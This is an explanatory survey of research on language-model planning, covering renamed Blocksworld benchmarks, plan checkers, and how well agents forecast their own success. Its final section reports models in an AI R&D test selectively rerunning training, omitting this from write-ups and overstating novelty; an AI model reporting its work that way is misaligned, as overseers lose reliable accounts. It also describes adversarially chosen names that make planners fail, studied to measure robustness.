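Formally, a planning problem has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting state $s_0$ and a set of goal states $G$. A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The function $\gamma(s,a)$ gives the state that follows when action $a$ is taken in state $s$, and it has no value if a precondition of $a$ fails there. A plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ is valid if

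$$s_t = \gamma(s_{t-1}, a_t) \text{ has a value for every } t, \quad \text{and } s_T \in G.$$

The standard example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing rests on it.

| Action | Preconditions | Main effects | Name in the "Mystery" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up X | X is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | the arm holds X | attack |
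| put down X | the arm holds X | X is clear and on the table; the arm is empty | succumb |
| stack X on Y | the arm holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; Y is no longer clear; the arm is empty | overcome |
| unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the arm is empty | the arm holds X; Y is clear | feast |

Suppose C starts on A, and B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

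| Step | Valid plan | Faulty plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | unstack C from A |
| 2 | put down C | put down C |
| 3 | pick up B | pick up A |
| 4 | stack B on C | stack A on B |
| 5 | pick up A | pick up B (breaks a precondition) |
| 6 | stack A on B | stack B on C |

The faulty plan looks sensible because its first four steps achieve half of the goal. But they leave A on top of B, and step 5 needs B to be clear.

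A program can find errors in a plan by following the state from step to step, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks right. Researchers usually write the problem in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) and check plans with a program called VAL. The action names are arbitrary, so if "stack" becomes "overcome" throughout, the same plans remain valid and a conventional planner does the same work. A language model that does worse on the renamed problem must rely partly on the words.

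Blocksworld is a closed task, like Go. The problem's text contains every fact needed to solve it, so a wrong plan shows a weakness in how the model uses the text.

### PlanBench and its Mystery version

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built the best-known test of this kind, *PlanBench* (2022). Its Mystery version of Blocksworld uses the names in the last column of the first table. It also renames the facts, so an empty arm becomes "harmony" and a held block becomes "pain".

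In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) reported results for ten language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the Mystery version of the same problems, no model reached 5%, and most solved none without a worked example. When the researchers also explained what each new name meant, GPT-4 still solved only 10%.

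They then tested o1-preview, an early version of the first OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery ones and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group reported a similar drop on package-delivery problems, from 94% to 52%. Even with ordinary names, o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 problems that needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it produced a full plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

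### The drop under renaming in newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems. They generated 45 new ones in each of eight domains, such as running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and stacking up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem, and VAL checked the plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The strongest conventional planner, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem.

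The researchers then replaced every name with a random string. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones from PlanBench.

| Model | Problems | Solved with ordinary names | Solved when renamed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 600 small | 376 | 5 (Mystery words) | 99% |
| o1-preview | 600 small | 587 | 224 (random strings) | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 hard | 20 | 0 | 100% |
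| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 hard | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 360 hard | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 360 hard | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 hard | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The two sets of problems differ too much for an exact comparison, but within the harder set, renaming left GPT-4.1 unable to solve any problems and hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted each problem only once, so part of the small difference in Gemini's results could be chance.

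Gemini 3.1 Pro's ability to recognise old puzzles under their new names explains little of the result. Its written reasoning shows that it often identified Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure alone. But in the four domains it never identified, it still solved 134 problems under random names, compared with 141 under ordinary ones. The model needed much more reasoning for the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text).

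Other recent models are less robust. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that GPT-5.4 solved only 33% of a sample of Mystery problems without help, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 97%. Their grader was another language model, which compared each plan with a reference answer, so it may have marked some valid plans wrong. But the same grader marked both models, and the 64-point gap is too wide to be explained by grading errors alone.

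### Names chosen to mislead

Names designed to make a language model fail can be harder for it than random ones. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent such names for a stronger model's planning problems, much as other researchers had trained a program to beat KataGo. A conventional solver confirmed that every renamed problem could still be solved. DeepSeek-R1's success rate on Blocksworld fell from 89% with ordinary names to 56% with random words and 33% with the invented names. On a task that involved fetching a key and unlocking a door, it fell from 83% to 73% and then 14%. The invented names also lowered the success rate of o4-mini, a model from another company that the small model had not been trained against.

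When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate the misleading names into ordinary ones, it recovered most of the meanings and, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier test, solved most of the translated problems. They suggest that models may struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time.

On a task of walking to an object, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning contained about 34 self-corrections, such as "wait", when it succeeded despite the tuned names, and about 4 when the names made it fail. A user who took self-correction as a sign of difficulty would have trusted the wrong plans more.

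### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Renaming the actions and facts in a planning problem can degrade a model's performance gradually. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of them in 40 Blocksworld problems and gave the problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model. It solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names changed, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all of them. It never declined to answer, so a user would see a complete plan every time and would not notice the decline.

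Failure was more abrupt when problems grew larger. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on building towers from blocks buried in other towers. The model found the shortest possible plan for problems with over 100 blocks in the goal tower. When the researchers reworded the same problems as changes to an abstract graph, failures began at about 90 blocks and became consistent after 150. They describe a switch from optimal plans to complete failure, with no intermediate stage of valid but longer plans. But in one series the model solved about 58% of the problems and only 21% optimally, so some valid plans were longer than necessary.

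The break may come from a limit on how much the model can write while reasoning. Successful attempts used about 47 tokens per step of the plan, and failed attempts clustered near the longest lengths. Unusually long reasoning might therefore be a warning sign on very large problems, but it was a poor guide to failures caused by misleading names. On the walking task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote less when it failed with the tuned names (about 11,600 tokens on average) than with ordinary names (about 13,900). On Blocksworld, the tuned names more than doubled the length from about 14,200 tokens, whether the model failed (about 30,500) or succeeded (about 34,400).

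### Planning first or acting step by step

These tests mostly ask for a complete plan at once, but agents often choose one action, see what happens and choose the next. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 50 problems in five domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, delivering packages, assigning internet traffic to servers and placing patients in hospital beds. The last two domains were new, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Ten problems had no solution, and the shortest valid plans for the others had 2 to 63 steps. The models read each problem in plain English, while a hidden PDDL version determined whether each action was allowed.

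The researchers chose four older models that do not reason at length before answering, because the prompting methods and agent designs they wanted to test were made for such models. To get complete plans, they tried six prompting methods, ranging from a direct request to a search over several partial plans. For step-by-step action, they tried three agent designs, all of which could call tools to read the task, look at the current state or take an action. An action with an unmet precondition ended the run, since such an action might be dangerous in a real system.

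| Model | Solvable problems solved when planning first (best method) | Solved when acting step by step (best design) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25% | 12.5% |

The table compares the best of six methods with the best of three, which slightly favours planning first. But comparing the simplest version of each approach gives the same order for all four models. Inapplicable actions, those with an unmet precondition, accounted for 89% of the failed plans and 84% of the failed step-by-step runs. Most of the other failures were sequences of allowed actions that did not reach the goal.

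In principle, acting step by step can never be worse than planning everything in advance. An agent could read the whole task with four calls, work out a complete plan and then carry it out, and the call limit was high enough for every successful plan in the study. The agents did not work this way. They looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the runs in which they acted at all, they never looked.

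That cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that plans first never looks at the state either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the likelier cause is overconfident commitment, in which an agent takes single actions before it has a complete plan, relying on unchecked assumptions about the state. They did not test this directly, but requiring each agent to write a full plan before its first action would be one way to do so.

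The information that tools return may also matter. In this study, an action returned only an acknowledgement. Obadinma and Zhu's step-by-step agent received an observation after every action. With DeepSeek-R1, it solved 99% of the door problems under ordinary names, compared with 83% when the model planned in one go. On Blocksworld, the step-by-step agent solved 64%, compared with 89% for planning in one go. The models and problems differ between the studies, so this only suggests that feedback helps on some tasks.

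One of the three agent designs added a critic, a separate call to the same model that reviewed every action before the agent took it. The share of runs that ended in an inapplicable action barely changed, from 67% to 66%. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not inspect the state itself, so it had no independent way to detect the agent's errors about the state. Each rejected proposal also used up one of the agent's limited calls, and the share of runs that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% to 15%. Weather ensembles had a similar weakness when every network shared the same ceiling on storm strength.

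Agents and planners hardly ever reported that a problem was impossible. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts at the unsolvable problems and in one of 1,440 attempts at the solvable ones. These reports were therefore almost always right, but the agents and planners failed to make them in about nine out of ten attempts at the unsolvable problems.

The study had 40 solvable problems and one run per combination, so it could detect only large differences. No prompting method or agent design beat the simplest one by a statistically significant margin after correction for multiple comparisons. The percentages are also weak evidence about newer models, which might plan fully before they act without being told to.

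### A plan checker outside the model

A critic that shares the agent's errors is of little use, but a program like VAL does not share them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed building planning systems around such programs in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). In its simplest form, an LLM-Modulo system works like this:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
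2. An independent program checks the plan against a formal model of the task.
3. If the plan fails, the program returns the error, such as the first unmet precondition, and the language model tries again.
4. The system outputs only a plan that passes. If no plan passes within the allowed number of attempts, it outputs none.

A checker that rejects invalid plans makes failures visible, because users get no plan instead of a bad one. Whether they also get more good plans depends on the language model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes is $1-(1-p)^k$. Four attempts at 40% give 87%, but four attempts at 1% give only 4%. Real attempts are not independent, since the model can repeat its mistakes or learn from the error messages, but the pattern is similar. In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026), feedback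 from a checker raised GPT-4o from 35.5% to 69.5% on Blocksworld and from 0% to 3.8% on the Mystery version. DeepSeek-R1 began at 43% on Mystery and gained 22 points.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend giving agents this kind of checker to stop inapplicable actions before they happen. They do not establish whether the agents would then recover.

The checker's guarantee holds only relative to its formal model, which someone has to write. *SokoBench* (2026), a test based on a box-pushing puzzle, gave language models a set of rules that people had written and verified, and left them to describe only the particular puzzle. Writing the rules by hand is practical for a puzzle with only a few, but an open task would require writing down every fact that might matter, as the Cyc project attempted to do for common sense.

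Language models can write the formal model themselves, with mixed results. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into PDDL, revise it using error messages and pass it to a conventional planner. This raised its score on the Mystery problems from 33% to 100% but brought no clear gain on scheduling and travel problems in everyday language. The researchers say that writing correct PDDL is a bottleneck for checkable planning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of such translations, language models usually wrote well-formed PDDL, but it had the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. A planner given PDDL with the wrong meaning will return a plan that is correct for a different problem. Translation can also be fragile. Obadinma and Zhu tested a method in which DeepSeek-R1 writes the problem as mathematics and code for a solver, and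 their misleading names cut its success on the door task from 98% to 3%.

Some tasks do not fit the formal language. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) argues that systems that translate problems into PDDL cannot handle uncertain outcomes or hidden facts, and that emotional or ethical questions may have no formal test of correctness. The first objection applies to the flight planner that treated forecasts as certain. A checker that used the same forecast would have approved the route between the two Texas storms, because a checker cannot catch problems that its own model leaves out.

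*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller versions of this problem in a simulation with 20 robots. A language model turned an operator's typed commands into plans, and a program checked the plans' structure. When the operator asked for a column, one plan placed the robots side by side. It passed because the program checked only whether the plan described a formation properly, not whether it was the one the operator wanted. In another run, the system reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point. A revised plan had dropped that robot from the list that the arrival check used.

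Tuzov and colleagues conclude that designers should compare the final assignments, goals and reports with the operator's original command. That command is in ordinary language, so a person or another language model has to interpret it. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati also allows for human experts as checkers. This gives people back the job of filtering out a program's bad advice, an arrangement that worried Woods in the 1980s.

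## Predicting when a language-model agent will fail

A plan checker needs a formal model of the task, and most of the work people give language-model agents has no such model. If a manager wants an agent to fix a fault in a payment system, for example, the agent, a second program or the user has to judge beforehand whether the job lies inside the agent's competence envelope. An agent that makes this judgment itself has to forecast its own chance of success, as the self-assessing robots did.

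### Scoring a forecast

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and succeeds at two, and three forecasters, A, B and C, have each estimated its chance of success on every task.

| Task | Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | failure | 75% | 45% | 40% |
| 3 | success | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | failure | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | failure | 55% | 25% | 40% |
| Average forecast | 40% succeeded | 70% | 40% | 40% |
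| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | | 0.265 | 0.175 | 0.240 |

These forecasters compare differently on calibration than on discrimination, the robot researchers' two measures. Forecaster A gave the tasks an average 70% chance of success, but only 40% succeeded, so A is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Forecaster C gave every task a 40% chance, so it is perfectly calibrated.

The robots' discrimination score is usually called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and it depends only on the order of the forecasts. Two successes and three failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. A orders every pair correctly except tasks 2 and 3, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. B's forecasts are A's minus 30 points, so they have the same order and the same AUROC. C's forecasts tie on every pair, and a tie counts as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

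The Brier score is the average squared error that weather researchers also used for record heat, and lower is better. For A it is

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.55^2}{5} = 0.265.$$

Overconfidence costs A so much that it scores worse than C, although A's forecasts contain information about the tasks and C's contain none.

### When to attempt a task

Let $G$ be the gain if the agent succeeds, $L$ the loss if it fails, and $p$ its chance of success. Declining the task gains and loses nothing. Attempting it is worthwhile on average if

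$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If a failure does as much harm as a success does good, the agent should attempt tasks it has more than a 50% chance of completing. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%.

With equal stakes, an agent that relied on forecaster A would attempt all five tasks and lose one unit overall. With B it would attempt only the first task and gain one unit. With C it would attempt nothing. A ranks the tasks exactly as well as B does, but an agent relying on A would have done better to decline them all.

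The harm from overconfidence depends on how much a failure costs relative to what a success earns. In one study, the coding model GPT-5.2 Codex solved 35% of its tasks, but after finishing the work it estimated its chance of success at 73% on average. With the 73% estimate, the rule recommends an attempt whenever a failure costs less than 2.7 times what a success earns. With the actual 35% rate, the limit is 0.54 times. If a failure costs twice what a success earns ($G$), the estimate implies an average profit of $0.19G$ per task, but the actual result is an average loss of $0.95G$.

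### Language models offered paid work

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) began by asking models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate, before trying, how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve (AUROC above 0.5). Newer and larger models were generally no better, though overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models. The researchers had to switch off the models' reasoning for this test, because a model that reasons at length could solve the task before giving its forecast.

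The models were then offered contracts. A correct program earned $1, a wrong one cost $1 and declining cost nothing, so accepting made money on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. Each model received nine contracts in a row, saw the result of each one it accepted, and went through 512 such sequences. Each model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

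GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, and its profit rose, even though its average forecast fell only a little and it got no better at ranking the tasks. Declining contracts at random would have earned nothing, because half of the remaining contracts would still have ended in failure. The profit must therefore have come from the model's existing ability to tell which tasks it was likely to complete, which it could use once it became more selective.

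Every model stayed overconfident, forecasting an average chance of success above 50% even after failing about half the time. But their decisions were close to rational given those forecasts. They accepted contracts above a fairly consistent, somewhat cautious threshold, so the main problem was the forecasts. The experiment probably makes the models look better than they would in real work, because the instructions told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The contracts also came only from tasks that either all or none of the models in the original group had solved, which leaves out the borderline tasks that are hardest to rank.

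In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software faults from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. They could make up to 70 tool calls and updated their forecast of success after each one. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their forecasts rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, which improved discrimination at first, but also rose slowly on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

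### Forecasts before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied when during a job a forecast is most useful. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder test whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. A second copy of the same model, which could read the project's files but not run code, made the forecasts. Each cell in the table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above the true success rate, with the AUROC in brackets.

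| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After seeing the finished patch | After seeing the patch, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 35 (0.62) | 39 (0.58) | 26 (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 (0.53) | 55 (0.51) | 40 (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 (0.64) | 34 (0.55) | 20 (0.64) |

After Gemini 3 Pro finished its work, its average forecast of success was 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. Its average forecast before starting was 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks by their chance of success.

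For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than forecasts made from the finished patch, even though the earlier forecaster had less information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT's score of 0.62 could plausibly be anything from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that forecasters who see a finished patch focus on how plausible it looks and less on how hard the task is. In one example, a forecaster gave a browser change a 45% chance of success beforehand because the exact name of a setting was hard to know. The forecaster that saw the patch gave it 82%, and the patch failed. Airline pilots who saw a finished route had a similar problem with the weather forecast.

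Forecasts during the work were no more useful. GPT's forecasts fell over time on 71% of tasks and Claude's on 97%, but they fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast of success was 17%, below its true success rate. A supervisor who stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have stopped successful attempts about as often as failed ones.

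Telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated forecasts of the three methods. For a one-line fix to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later part of the program would still drop the new field and estimated 25%, and the patch failed. The bug-hunting review cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

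Telling a model to be critical can lower all its forecasts equally, which improves calibration when most attempts fail but does not help identify the failures. GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount on successful patches (11 points) as on failed ones (12 points). Gemini's fell by 5 and 18 points and Claude's by 8 and 16, which suggests that they found real bugs. However, the difference between successful and failed patches was not statistically significant for either model.

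Simple arithmetic can replace a method that only shifts the forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's ordinary forecasts to fit the actual outcomes, which reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. With the bug-hunting instruction, the error was 0.30. But rescaling preserves the order of the forecasts, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. If the forecasts for successes and failures follow two normal curves consistent with this AUROC, then 95% of the rescaled forecasts would lie between about 23% and 49%. An agent that loses as much from a failure as it gains from a success would decline almost everything, and one that loses only a fifth as much would attempt almost everything. When discrimination is this weak, even perfectly calibrated forecasts are of little use unless the user's threshold falls inside that narrow band.

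Asking several models does not solve the problem either. When three models predicted before the work began whether an attempt would pass, they all agreed in 87% of cases, but their shared prediction was right in only 13% of those. When they were instructed to look for bugs, they all agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

The measured success rates may be too low. According to Simon Willison, OpenAI estimated after an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, so the test may have marked some good patches as failures. The most generous correction, counting 30 more successes for each model, would raise the rates to 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. All three models would still be overconfident, having forecast 73%, 77% and 61%, though Claude only slightly. The real error is probably much smaller than 30 tasks, because the agents are unlikely to have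 solved every broken one.

### Training an agent to forecast

These studies used models as they came, but developers can also train a model to forecast. The Brier score suits this purpose because exaggeration never pays. If the true chance is $p$ and the model states $c$, its expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $c = p$.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from 2024, to complete tasks and predict whether it would succeed. The model played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With each action, it estimated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. In each round of training, it made six attempts at each of four tasks. The reward for an action depended on whether the attempt succeeded and how close the estimate was to that outcome. Hathidara tested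 four versions of the reward.

Training reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the model still solved about 20% of its tasks. The model could have made most of this improvement without learning to judge individual tasks. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts took more steps, but the untrained model forecast a 47.5% chance of success on average. A program that always answered 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054, compared with 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained versions.

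The ranking results are more informative, but a forecast can rank well for different reasons. Suppose an agent succeeds on three of four attempts at an easy task and one of four at a hard task. It forecasts a 75% chance of success for every attempt at the easy task and 25% for every attempt at the hard one. Its AUROC over all eight attempts is 0.75, although its forecasts do not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. Hathidara therefore measured discrimination between tasks and within tasks separately. The table covers the first three steps of each attempt.

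| What the AUROC compares | Before training | After training (four versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Tasks, by their average forecast | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

All four versions raised the overall figure by improving the ranking between tasks, although that gain was statistically significant in only one. There was no detectable gain within tasks, and no version met the criterion for within-task improvement that Hathidara had set in advance.

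The trained model also recognised difficult tasks sooner. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained model's most likely first forecast was exactly 50% every time. After training, the model's first forecast, made before the game had responded to any action, ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70. A supervisor could use that signal to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not when to abandon an attempt that has started badly.

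Results were better on a different text game, TextWorld. The within-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt. Each of these results comes from a single training run with a small model, so it is unclear how far they apply to larger agents.

Training a language model to predict its own errors works less well on unfamiliar subjects. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten openly available models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On other subjects, it followed only how consistent their answers were. A model that would pick the same wrong answer 19 times out of 20 would therefore be very confident of it, so trained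 confidence is least informative on unfamiliar questions that the model consistently gets wrong, where users need it most.

### Newer models

Findings about language models go out of date quickly. Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models, and that most had weakened substantially or no longer held within 15 months of publication. Barkan and colleagues' results are a year old, so they might no longer apply.

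Later models, however, have remained overconfident. *AgentTime* (2026) asked models to estimate their scores on ProgramBench, a coding test with hidden checks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each task. The later GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself consistently, sometimes estimating a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. On one task involving the code of the PHP programming language, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 noticed that the work had gone badly but still estimated about 70%. Their actual scores were 7% and 14.5%. Because the models estimated scores rather than chances of success, these gaps are not directly comparable with those in the earlier studies.

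*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on two sets of command-line tasks before starting work. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. All the models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. If this pattern continues on still harder tasks, overconfidence will be worst near the edge of the competence envelope.

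Even the strongest models still have limits beyond which they fail. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

### Reports that overstate the result

Users often judge an agent by its account of what it did, without asking for a forecast. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that shows how misleading such accounts can be. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help.

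Both models had rerun nearly identical training and kept the better results. This can make even a useless method look like an improvement, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were.

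An overconfident forecast and a selective report need different remedies. Someone who has recorded many of an agent's forecasts can rescale them to correct the overconfidence, as Kaddour and colleagues did. Rescaling cannot recover reruns that a report leaves out, so a reviewer has to check the logs. This takes expert time, which reduces what the agent saves.

Newer models did better on Epoch's test, but their training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method, gave up, and presented a change that contributed little as its main innovation.

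### What users can predict

In a well-known 2023 experiment on people's ability to sense a language model's limits, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. The researchers also designed a business case to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, which required combining a spreadsheet with details from interviews. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved it, compared with 60–70% of those with it. The researchers called the edge of the model's abilities a "jagged" frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it.

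GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models might well solve that case. The result is still useful evidence about people, who often accepted a bad answer even though they had the skill to solve the problem themselves. Similarly, the four pilots accepted the route between two Texas storms even though they had the skill to judge it, and afterwards called it a very poor choice.

People seem to predict a model's failures from how hard a task would be for a person. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate after it made errors on easy tasks than after it made errors on hard ones. This is a sensible way to judge people, but it can mislead with language models, whose errors may depend on details a person would barely notice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved most of its door-and-key puzzles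 but failed most of the same puzzles after researchers renamed the actions.

Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in CMU's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that people read a furrowed brow or a slow answer as a sign of doubt, and that a chatbot offers fewer such cues. Oppenheimer and colleagues compared people's confidence in their own answers with that of language models, on trivia and on guessing what drawings showed. According to Barkan and colleagues' summary, the models' confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's did, or better. A user who asks a chatbot how confident it is may therefore get a signal as good as a colleague's, but with fewer other signs to check it against.

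Human experts can sometimes predict a language model's failures better than the model can. *SciPredict* (2026) had language models predict the outcomes of scientific experiments and rate their own confidence. Those ratings did not separate right predictions from wrong ones, but the models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict.

This seems to conflict with the consultant experiment, but the scientists rated a question, while the consultants had to evaluate a persuasive answer. Kaddour and colleagues' models also tended to rank tasks slightly better before they saw a finished patch than after. Before reading the agent's output, a user could write down how likely it is to succeed, though none of these studies tested whether this habit improves decisions.

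A record of past results would help a user predict failure only if it covered tasks very similar to the new one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Performance also varied widely between prediction tasks that used the same dataset. A model that predicts people's incomes well from a survey may predict their health badly from the same survey, so users have to test each kind of prediction separately.
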